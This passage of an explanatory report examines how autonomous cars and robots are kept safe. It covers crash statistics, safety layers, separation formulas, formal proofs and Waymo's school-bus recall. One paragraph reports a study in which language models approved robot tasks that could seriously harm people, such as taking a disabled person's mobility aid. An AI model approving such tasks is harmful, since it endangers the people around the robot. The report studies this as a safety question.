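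Robotaxis also drive around empty, with nobody inside to injure. About half of Waymo's cars in the crashes IIHS counted had no occupants. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes an injury. Waymo answers that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that deployed an airbag fell by about as much as crashes that caused an injury. This is a good reply for crashes in general, but it is less conclusive for serious injuries, because three crashes are too few to compare empty cars with occupied ones.

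### Who drives, and who reports

Remote staff help the cars, so some critics doubt that the record measures the machine at all. Waymo replies that an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. The crash rate describes the cars and their staff together, which is the right measure for a passenger as long as the staff can keep up. The rate from ordinary days would be a poor guide to safety during an event like the San Francisco power cut.

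Tesla's staff can drive its robotaxis remotely. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a remote operator who drove a car over a kerb into a metal fence. Motorhead counts five crashes under remote driving, all of which Tesla reported as happening with its automated system engaged. It would be wrong to blame the software for these crashes, but leaving them out would hide situations it couldn't handle, since in four of the five the car had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself.

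Waymo's researchers wrote much of the research on its safety, and the company supplies the mileage data that everyone else uses, including IIHS. It does publish its data so that others can repeat the calculations, and it would risk action from NHTSA if it hid an injury crash. The companies' descriptions of crashes are less reliable. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had hit the other party, but the language model Jang used identified this from the company's description in only seven. Jang attributes the difference to the way operators frame events. The model may also have made mistakes, but anyone who relies on these descriptions, as IIHS did, should expect some bias in the companies' favour.

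### Rare disasters and shifted risk

The intervals above were calculated as if crashes were independent. But cars in one fleet share software, so one circumstance can cause many failures at once, as when seven Waymo cars drove into a closed freeway lane on the same day.

Suppose a fleet has two serious crashes in a normal year, but once every 20 years an earthquake causes 100 more in an hour. The long-run average is seven a year, but in 19 years out of 20 the record would show about two. A statistician using that record would calculate a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number, and recording more miles on ordinary days wouldn't correct the estimate.

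Koopman and Widen's concern that a fleet could reduce total harm while endangering one group more is easier to check. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so its own figures show no sign that it has protected passengers at the expense of people outside the car. Teoh and colleagues found a cyclist crash rate 19% above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from less than half the human rate to more than three times it. They also note that companies must report even very minor contact with a cyclist, which people seldom report.

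Broad categories can still hide a shift. The pedestrian figure doesn't separate children from adults, or people in wheelchairs from people on foot. A fleet could protect most pedestrians very well but recognise wheelchairs poorly, and the total would barely change.

### The next unusual situation

Someone taking an ordinary Waymo trip on the kind of street where its cars have driven millions of miles has good reason to expect a lower risk of injury than with an average human driver. But Waymo's average injury rate is of little use for predicting what the car will do in a situation it rarely encounters.

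Suppose an unusual situation makes up one mile in 100,000. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would then include about 2,700 miles of it. If the cars had no serious crashes in those miles, the $3/p$ rule would show only that they have fewer than one serious crash per 900 miles in that situation. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have one per 4.8 million miles overall. If the cars did have one serious crash per 900 miles there, this would add about three to the three already in the record, and the total would still be about 90% below the human benchmark.

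Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state road-safety offices, argues in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge self-driving cars by data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video. He is right about the overall danger, which no single video can measure, but one incident can reveal a defect that every car in the fleet shares. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles because of one empty car in a flood. It also issued a recall over how its cars behaved around stopped school buses, despite its low rate of pedestrian injuries.

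Waymo uses a safety case and tests of each new software version to decide whether that version is safe enough to release. It uses its crash record only after release, to check whether the process worked.

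## Can an unpredictable machine be kept within safe limits?

Engineers who want predictability within limits have to show that a machine never enters certain dangerous states. A good safety record doesn't show this, because it describes what a fleet did on average. Engineers can often show it when the danger depends on distances and speeds, as when a robot arm might reach a worker or a car might run into the one ahead. But every such limit relies on assumptions about the surroundings, the sensors and the brakes.

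### Restricting the conditions

The simplest way to keep an unpredictable machine within safe limits is to restrict its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate. The cage around a welding arm does this, and it would work even if nobody understood the arm's software.

Safety standards, too, apply only within restricted domains. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition excludes explosive atmospheres, extreme climates, mobile platforms, household robots, and service robots that deal with the public.

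Some restrictions apply to people. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes a machine that detects workers with an infrared camera. The camera must be able to detect a worker's body heat through clothing, so the manufacturer may have to limit what workers wear. Unlike a fence, this restriction depends on people remembering it, and it fails if someone forgets and wears a thick jacket to work.

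A machine restricted to a domain also needs a plan for when it leaves that domain. Waymo's weather controls in Atlanta failed in this situation because the flood came before the warning. Farrell and colleagues describe an inspection drone for underground mines, where there is no GPS and the drone may lose its signal. Its engineers concentrated on making it retrace its path and land safely by itself, which should work as long as nothing has blocked the path. A machine that spends 99.9% of a ten-hour shift inside its domain still spends 36 seconds outside it, where a guarantee limited to the domain doesn't apply.

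### Letting a simple controller overrule a complex one

A safety layer is a simpler, separately checked mechanism that can override the main controller. In a common design called the Simplex architecture, a complex controller proposes an action, and a monitor checks whether a simple controller could still bring the machine to safety if the action went ahead. If so, the machine carries out the action; otherwise, the simple controller takes over, usually by braking. The complex controller can be a neural network whose behavior nobody can predict, because the safety proof only has to cover the monitor and the simple controller.

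The monitor has to intervene early enough for the machine to stop in time. Suppose a warehouse cart travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the cart can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. The monitor must therefore trigger braking once an obstacle is within 1.2 metres, or earlier if the complex controller could speed the cart up between checks.

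Some safety layers correct the proposed action gradually instead of waiting and then braking hard. Engineers define a margin $h$, such as the distance left before a collision becomes unavoidable, and allow only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that they choose. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, a margin of 2 metres may shrink by at most 2 metres per second, a margin of 10 cm by at most 10 cm per second, and a margin of zero not at all. Engineers call $h$ a control barrier function.

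*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that the current distance between a robot and a person is not a cautious enough safety margin, because the two can get much closer while the robot brakes. Its safety layer therefore predicts the smallest distance between them during braking and uses that as the margin.

The monitor also needs correct information. In another case study that Farrell and colleagues collected, a monitor tracked the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human operator in a simulated warehouse. A simulator can supply the operator's exact position, but a monitor in a real warehouse has to rely on sensors. If it uses the same camera and person detector as the complex controller, both can fail when the detector misses someone.

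Finally, the simple controller's fallback action has to be safe. When Cruise's car carried out its fallback after the San Francisco collision, it dragged a woman along the street.

### Keeping a robot arm away from people

Many factories use a safety layer called speed and separation monitoring. In the robot cells described by *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot works at normal speed while both are empty, slows down as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person reaches the protective field. If the protective field ended 1 metre from the robot and the warning field ended at 3 metres, the robot would run at half speed when a person was 2 metres away.

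The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. Engineers calculate the distance with a formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 moved the formula into a binding annex. As Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues (2021), in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, present it, the required separation is

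$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

The first term is how far the person walks, at speed $v_h$, while the robot reacts (time $T_r$) and stops (time $T_s$). The second is how far the robot moves, at speed $v_r$, before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ is how far a person or a hand can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

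*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through an example. A person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the standard value when nobody measures the person's speed. The robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.5 seconds and 0.25 metres to stop. The remaining three terms add up to 0.33 metres. The required separation is then

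$$1.6 \times 0.7 + 1 \times 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.33 = 1.90 \text{ metres}.$$

The table shows what happens to this result when one of the numbers changes.

| Change | Required separation |
|---|---|
| None | 1.90 m |
| The robot reacts in 0.4 seconds instead of 0.2 | 2.42 m |
| The person runs at 3 metres per second | 2.88 m |
| The robot brakes half as hard | 2.95 m |

All of these changes are plausible. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* warns that heat, the robot's load, the floor surface, wear and dirty sensors all affect the values during operation. In its example, a measured separation of 2.0 metres is 10 cm more than needed with the original values, but about 86 cm too short under the actual conditions.

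Engineers can also put inconsistent numbers into the formula. Escaida Navarro and colleagues calculate a separation of 23.6 cm for a UR10e, a common collaborative arm, leaving out the terms that depend on the sensor. They assume that the arm moves at 5 metres per second, stops within 0.1 seconds and travels 5 cm while stopping. But an arm that slows evenly from that speed and stops in 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm. With that stopping distance, the required separation would be about 44 cm.

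A learned component can supply the person's position, but its errors are harder to fit into the formula. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that engineers have to use the longest time the software might take, not the typical time, and to allow for hardware faults. They can also allow for position errors, adding 20 cm to the separation distance if the detector may be wrong by up to 20 cm. But no extra distance makes up for a detector that sometimes misses a person altogether.

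Larger separations take up floor space and slow production. The alternative is to let the robot touch people but limit how hard it can press or hit. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 revision lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body and requires measuring contact on the actual installation. They expect monitoring or fences to remain the better choice for many fast robots, since a robot that is allowed to touch people has to move gently.

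### Keeping a car from hitting the one ahead

Engineers can't guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't escape if one swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua therefore aim for a car that never *causes* a crash in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The three worked at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" into formulas.

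For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its maximum rate $B$ while the rear car is still accelerating at rate $a$. After the response time, the rear car brakes at a rate of at least $b$. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

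Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The rear car brakes at 4 or more and the front car at 8 or less. The required distance is

$$10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40 \text{ metres},$$

or about two seconds of driving.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule never runs into the one ahead. The car starts from a safe distance. When the distance becomes unsafe, the car has the response time to react and must then brake until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that it doesn't hit the front car in the meantime. A stopped car may not set off until the distance is safe. Either way, the car continues from a safe situation, so the same argument applies to every later braking manoeuvre.

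Now suppose that rain reduces the rear car's braking to 2 metres per second squared, which raises the required distance to about 96 metres. The front car would probably brake less hard in the rain too, and if its maximum braking fell to 4 metres per second squared, the required distance would be about 70 metres. If the rear car's software were still set for a dry road and kept a distance of 40 metres, the car could hit the one in front at about 11 metres per second, or 25 mph. The proof would still be valid, but only for a car that could brake as hard as the proof assumes.

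*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, explains that $b$ stands for comfortable braking, so the rear car has some braking power in reserve on a dry road but may have none on a wet one. It also notes that the rear car may do anything within its acceleration limit during the response time. Engineers therefore don't have to know what the complex controller will do in that half second, which makes the rule suitable for a safety layer.

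The rear car can't measure how hard the car in front can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than assumed, the proof fails and there might be a crash. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would remove this danger, but would increase the required distance in the dry-road example from 40 to 65 metres. If each car is 5 metres long, a lane would then carry about 1,020 cars an hour at 45 mph instead of 1,590. Human drivers would probably also move into the gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, since each choice trades safety against the flow of traffic.

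The car also has to perceive the one in front correctly. If it estimates the front car's speed at 20 metres per second and the true speed is 15, it will calculate a required distance of 40 metres when it needs about 51. If it doesn't detect the front car at all, it can't apply the formula.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose dealing with this by using at least two independent sensing systems. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving, which nobody could test directly, but they say that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to test the sensing. As a rough calculation, if each of two systems makes a dangerous error once in 32,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the $3/p$ rule, engineers need about 95,000 hours without an error to support that error rate for each system.

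Independence is a strong assumption. If heavy spray from a lorry blinds both systems once in a million hours, they fail together a thousand times more often than the target allows, however rarely either fails for other reasons. Engineers can reduce this danger by combining sensors that work on different physical principles, but they would need far more than 100,000 hours of data to show that no such common cause remains.

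### What a mathematical proof covers

In formal verification, engineers describe a system and its requirements mathematically, then prove that the system meets the requirements. A proof can cover every combination of speeds and distances, including those nobody would have thought to try, whereas each test checks only one.

Decision rules suit this method well. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the RSS rules, including the one for two cars driving towards each other in the same lane, which it treats separately from following another car. Both cars have to brake in this situation. With the dry-road values above and both cars braking at 4 metres per second squared, they need a distance of about 131 metres. The proof assumes that a car can switch between forward and reverse only when it has stopped. Anyone verifying a rule has to state even such obvious assumptions, which lets engineers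 check whether they are true of the actual car.

A proof about a robot's software does not guarantee that its sensors are correct. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot in Bristol that helps a person assemble a table by handing over the heavy legs. Before the handover, the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure all have to be right. Researchers can prove that the robot never lets go until its software has registered all three. But if the gaze sensor wrongly registers that the person is looking, the robot will let go as the rule requires, and the proof will still be correct. This is one reason the researchers combined formal verification with simulation.

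Engineers can also prove some things about small neural networks. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford University presented Reluplex, a program for doing this, and applied it to an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Each of the system's networks had 300 artificial neurons and used five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, to recommend a turn. The researchers proved that one of the networks always recommends a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

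Each of those neurons either passes on a signal or outputs zero, so a network of 300 has $2^{300}$ possible combinations, far too many to try one by one. Reluplex can rule out large groups of them at once. The networks that interpret camera images are much larger, and proofs about them take far more computing time or become impossible.

Image recognition poses a harder problem, which even unlimited computing power would not solve. An engineer can write down "close and approaching from the left" exactly, because it is a condition on a few numbers. Nobody can do the same for the arrangements of pixels that show a pedestrian, so there is no complete requirement to prove. Engineers can prove something weaker, for example that a network keeps the same label when every pixel of a certain picture becomes slightly lighter or darker. This is useful protection against small disturbances, but if the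 network has mistaken a pedestrian in the original picture for a signpost, the proof shows that it will make the same mistake in every picture the proof covers.

### When stopping is dangerous

Most safety layers for factory robots end by stopping the machine, but a humanoid may fall on someone if its power goes off. It could kneel or sit down first, but that takes power and a working balance controller. The emergency stop then depends on the same complex software it is supposed to protect people from.

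Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, argued in 2025 that this danger grows quickly with size. A robot twice as tall as another, with the same proportions and materials, weighs eight times as much, so it carries eight times as much energy at the same speed. It also has twice as far to fall, so a fall releases about 16 times as much energy. So the fact that a small humanoid only bruises someone's foot is poor evidence about the harm a full-sized one could do. Brooks advised people to stay at least three metres away from full-sized walking robots.

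Lighter materials can weaken this effect, and a heavy base on wheels can remove most of the danger of falling. Brooks has a commercial interest in the subject, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but the relationship between size and weight follows from geometry.

Engineers can put a humanoid behind a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when somebody breaks one. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines such a setup. The curtain must be at least

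$$S = KT + C$$

from the robot, where $K$ is the person's assumed speed, $T$ is the time the whole system takes to stop, and $C$ allows for how far a hand can reach through before the curtain detects it. For someone walking at 1.6 metres per second, a total stopping time of 1 second and a $C$ of 13 cm, the distance is 1.73 metres.

A humanoid makes both $K$ and $T$ uncertain. Its stopping time depends on how its software keeps it balanced and on where it is in its stride when the signal arrives. It can also walk towards the curtain. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot and the person approach each other at 2.1 metres per second, and the required distance rises to 2.23 metres. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* uses the longest stopping time measured and limits where and how fast the robot may walk. It says that established methods can assess the sensors and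 the safety controller, but doesn't claim a certified distance for the whole system. This is the right amount of caution, because a stop may take longer than any of those measured.

ISO 25785-1, the standard for industrial robots that balance themselves, had reached the committee-draft stage by mid-2026, so committee members were reviewing a text that may still change. The draft covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots, and ISO plans a second part on how to integrate them into a workplace. Balance was chosen as the defining feature partly because the industry, ZDNet Korea reports, found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is. ZDNet Korea also reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard.

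China is preparing a much broader set of rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft government plan to complete at least 100 standards by 2028. They would cover subjects from capability tests to safety and ethics. China had developed more than 400 humanoid models by July 2026, over half of the world's total. The number of standards matters less than whether they settle hard problems, such as how a robot should behave when it loses its balance next to someone.

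### Whether language models recognise physical danger

A robot that takes spoken instructions can cause harm without hitting anyone. It might put a plastic bowl on a hot stove or leave a knife within reach of a child. Rules about how close the robot may come to people don't cover such dangers, and nobody can list them all, so some developers rely on a language model to recognise them.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind used their ASIMOV benchmark to test how well models judge dangerous or undesirable situations. They based the situations on hospital injury reports and pictures of real scenes. The best result was 84.3% agreement with human judgements, from a model given written rules of conduct. A second version, released later that year, added videos and tests of whether models respect a particular robot's physical limits, such as how much it can lift.

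An agreement rate of 84.3% is far from a guarantee that a robot will never cross a safety limit. But it doesn't mean that the robot would act dangerously one time in six, because the benchmark contains far more hazards than an ordinary day in a kitchen, and models can also err by being too cautious.

In a 2025 study, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues from King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University asked several widely used language models to assess tasks for a robot, some of them harmful or unlawful. Every model approved at least one task that could seriously harm someone, such as taking away a disabled person's mobility aid. The models only gave written answers, and a real robot might have been unable to carry out the task or might have had other protections.

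Both studies used models that newer ones have replaced, so their scores are poor estimates of what current systems can do. A robot with a higher-scoring model would be more predictable on average, but it could still act outside safe limits, because a model that answers every test question correctly may misjudge a situation the test left out.

### Keeping AI out of the safety function

Many safety engineers conclude that AI should do the work and a simpler system should protect people. In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, a safety officer at the robot maker Vecna accepts AI for navigation and route planning but not for safety decisions, because it can behave unpredictably in unusual situations. The regulators at the Manchester workshop wanted a similar separation.

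Error rates support this view. Adler and Klaes report that a safety function at the strictest level of the usual industrial standard may fail at most once in every 10,000 times a machine needs it. Learned components for common classification tasks typically err once in every 10 to 1,000 times. Factory robots generally have to meet a less strict level, so the gap is smaller for them. The figures date from 2022, and the official targets apply to random hardware faults, not software mistakes. Still, a manufacturer would need unusually good evidence to show that a learned detector is as dependable as a certified scanner.

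Simple protection makes machines less useful. A laser scanner detects that something has entered the protective field but cannot distinguish a person from a cardboard box, so the robot stops for both. If each stop lasts 20 seconds, 30 stops take up about 2% of an eight-hour shift, but 300 take up 21%. Workers or managers may then be tempted to shrink the field or switch the scanner off. Adler and Klaes add that a mobile robot with traditional protection makes an emergency stop where a more capable one could steer around the person. They worry that rules that make no room for AI could prevent the sale of machines that would have made workplaces safer.

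Engineers can recover some of the lost usefulness by letting AI make the robot more cautious but never less cautious. A learned detector might notice a person behind a shelf and slow the robot early, so that the scanner rarely has to stop it. If the detector misses the person, the scanner still stops the robot.

This arrangement needs a simple sensor that can detect the danger by itself. In a factory, anything that enters the protective field can count as a person, because an unnecessary stop only delays work. A car on a motorway can't treat every object that way, since braking hard for a road sign can cause a crash. It has to distinguish signs from vehicles and pedestrians, which currently requires learned components. Even if the formula for the following distance contains no AI, its inputs therefore come from a perception system that does.

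## Do repairs after deployment close the gap?

Engineers can't foresee every situation, but they can correct a machine after it handles one badly. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022), in *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, explain that ISO 21448 requires carmakers to have a process for monitoring a function in use before they can release it. Successful repairs mostly make a machine more predictable on average, because it repeats a mistake less often. They can also make it more predictable within limits, if engineers find and replace a false assumption.

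### How the correction loop works

Engineers correct a deployed machine by detecting a problem, finding its cause, changing the software or the operating limits, retesting, releasing the change, and watching for the problem to return.

Suppose a delivery robot tips over at a kerb and reports the fall. Its records show that it met the kerb at an angle. The engineers change the software so that robots approach kerbs head-on. They then repeat the old tests, send the update to a few robots and then to the rest, and count later falls.

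Any of these steps can go wrong. Robots that wobble without falling may send no report, so the engineers learn of the problem late. If worn wheels also make robots tip over, correcting the angle won't fix the wheels. A robot that turns to face the kerb may block someone in a wheelchair, a problem the old tests didn't cover. And the city may install steeper kerbs a month after the update.

### Waymo and the school buses

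American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. In 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing down for these buses. The dates up to December 2025 come mainly from Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Date of the software release that Waymo later identified as defective; most of the fleet received it in mid-September |
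| September 22 | First known case of the defect |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found a cause |
| October 17 | NHTSA opened its first inquiry |
| October 30 | Waymo decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | The fix reached all affected cars |
| December 10 | Waymo filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| January 12, 2026 | A Waymo car with the fix passed a stopped bus in Austin |
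| January 23 | The NTSB opened an investigation |
| November 6 | NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles |

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the problem from the media, and its opening summary listed no reports from Waymo. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo's monitoring found some cases, including one that led to no citation. But there had been no crashes, and outsiders could count violations in Austin largely because the buses there have cameras.

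Waymo traced the behaviour to a feature that keeps its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. In ISO's terms this looks like a specification insufficiency, a wrong order of priorities in the existing feature that did no harm until an update to another part of the software exposed it. Tests of the new predictions alone might not have revealed the problem.

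### Whether Waymo found the whole cause

The fix stopped the software from ranking "don't obstruct the bus" above "stay stopped". But the August release can't explain every violation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, three months before that release. In Austin, the school district recorded 19 violations between August 19 and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven violations there remain unexplained. The update also included other school bus improvements, which the filing doesn't describe, so Waymo may have addressed more causes than it named.

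The January case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

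A rule to stay stopped for a bus with active signals works only if the car detects that the signals are active. Here the detection was uncertain and a person supplied the wrong answer, so the November fix could have worked as intended without preventing the violation. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause and intends to issue safety recommendations.

NHTSA opened the recall query to examine whether the November fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Its filing, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, states that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A query can lead NHTSA to demand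 a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

Reuters also mentions the 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The last of these happened on November 14, three days before Waymo finished updating its cars, so they are separate from the incidents after the fix.

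### What a count can show

As with Tesla's crash counts, the number of violations means little without a measure of exposure, here the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. Neither Waymo's recall filing nor the coverage of the query gives this figure. The statement that most incidents came after the fix is especially hard to interpret because the period after the fix was much longer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet committed 25 violations in the 13 school weeks before a fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it. Then 55% of the violations came after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell from 1.9 to 1. If the fleet also grew and met twice as many school buses each week after the fix, violations per encounter fell by about 74%. Publicity also complicates the comparison, because school districts that have heard of a problem may look harder for it.

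Austin's figures are too small to show whether the fix worked. The 19 violations up to mid-November amount to about 1.5 a week. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 by mid-January, five more. Allowing for about three weeks of holidays, the old rate would have produced about eight in that time. If the fix had achieved nothing, there would still have been roughly a one in five chance of seeing five or fewer.

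Even so, a single confirmed violation after the fix shows that the cars could still pass a stopped bus illegally, and the law requires drivers to stop every time. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's safety chief says the update made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. That could be true while the cars kept breaking the law, so it doesn't answer the district's complaint. Checking the claim would take the rate of violations per encounter for both Waymo and human drivers.

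If Waymo's claim about the months since March is complete, its cars have probably improved a great deal. Those months include the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues one. But suppose the period contained about 20 school weeks in Austin, with Waymo's cars and the bus cameras operating as before. By the $3/p$ rule, no violations in 20 weeks would put the rate below about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the autumn 2025 rate. Several violations came between the November fix and March, so later changes may account for much of the improvement.

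### Repairing the same behaviour three times

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly entered freeway construction zones. In April 2026, according to a later filing with NHTSA, cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures. In May, the seven cars described earlier drove between cones, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began updating the software on June 16 and started to resume freeway service on June 25.

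On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing the traffic behind them. After California's freeway ban, Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The company said nobody was hurt in the construction zones and that it would continue testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

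Construction zones vary so much that a repair can work for one kind and fail for another. A car that now avoids closed ramps may still misread a row of cones. Waymo has not published the cause of the November incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether the June software failed in situations it was meant to handle or in new ones. California will keep the ban in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

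A ban on freeway driving, like the cage around a welding arm, works even if nobody understands the cause of the problem. Austin's school district asked Waymo for a similar restriction, no driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning or from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, and was still asking in January. This would have cost the company far more than leaving freeways for a few weeks, because it covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. But it would have prevented the January violation, which happened despite the software fix.

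### How fast engineers can repair safely

Nouri and colleagues, two of whom worked at Volvo Cars, interviewed eight car-industry practitioners about continuous monitoring and updating of automated driving. They combined the interviews with a review of standards and identified nine challenges. Most come from the work that a safety-related change requires. Engineers first have to determine which other parts the change affects. They may also have to redo the hazard analysis, which takes weeks to months, even for a slight change to the car's speed range.

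Companies therefore tend to collect several changes and analyse them together. This saves work but delays each repair and the data engineers would get from using it. Combining changes probably also makes a new problem harder to trace, because any of them might have caused it.

Nouri and colleagues call retesting the main challenge. Engineers have to check the new part and make sure it has not disturbed the parts they left alone. The August release shows why the second check matters, because the feature that sent cars past school buses had not changed. The industry still finds it enormously difficult to choose the right tools for evaluating each new version of a learned component. Some repairs also need more than software. For example, a car that needs to detect objects further away may need a new sensor.

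The study drew on eight people from the researchers' own network, who can't represent the industry, and the researchers kept notes instead of full transcripts. It dates from 2022 and describes established carmakers with long-standing procedures. Waymo updated the first cars six days after deciding to repair its school-bus software. It reported that the fix had passed validation but didn't describe the tests. The speed is defensible because each week of delay meant more cars passing buses, but it left little time to look for other causes.

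### Keeping the safety case up to date

Burton and colleagues argued in 2026 that engineers should revise the safety case throughout a machine's operation. The machine and its surroundings both change after launch, so a safety case that nobody revises goes out of date.

The school-bus case shows what a revision might involve. An argument that a car stays stopped for a school bus could assume that the software recognises the signals, that no other goal outranks staying stopped, and that remote assistants answer correctly. The August update made the second assumption false, and the January violation contradicted the third. If engineers had checked the third assumption with a measurement, such as the share of remote answers a second person judged wrong, they could have noticed a weakness before a car passed a bus. They would also have needed to decide beforehand how many wrong answers should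 trigger a review.

In practice the documents are hard to maintain. Nouri and colleagues report that companies often write the argument as ordinary prose and keep the supporting evidence in many tools, so it takes a lot of work to find everything a change affects. A company might also revise the claim to fit the machine. "The car stays stopped for school buses" could become "the car passes school buses less often than human drivers do", which is a weaker promise. Someone independent therefore needs to check whether the evidence has improved or only the wording has changed.

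### One lesson or one error for the whole fleet

The case for updates is that thousands of cars can benefit from one car's mistake. Waymo corrected 3,067 cars in 12 days, whereas human drivers mostly learn one at a time. Nouri and colleagues see continuous updating as a way to respond quickly to design flaws found after deployment.

Human drivers do learn, though. An Austin school police official said that about 98% of people cited for passing a school bus that semester did not receive a second citation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This makes Waymo look bad, but it compares a whole fleet with individual drivers. If the 24 violations came from 24 different cars, no car repeated its offence. But the cars share their software, so it is reasonable to expect the first citation to lead to a correction in all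 of them.

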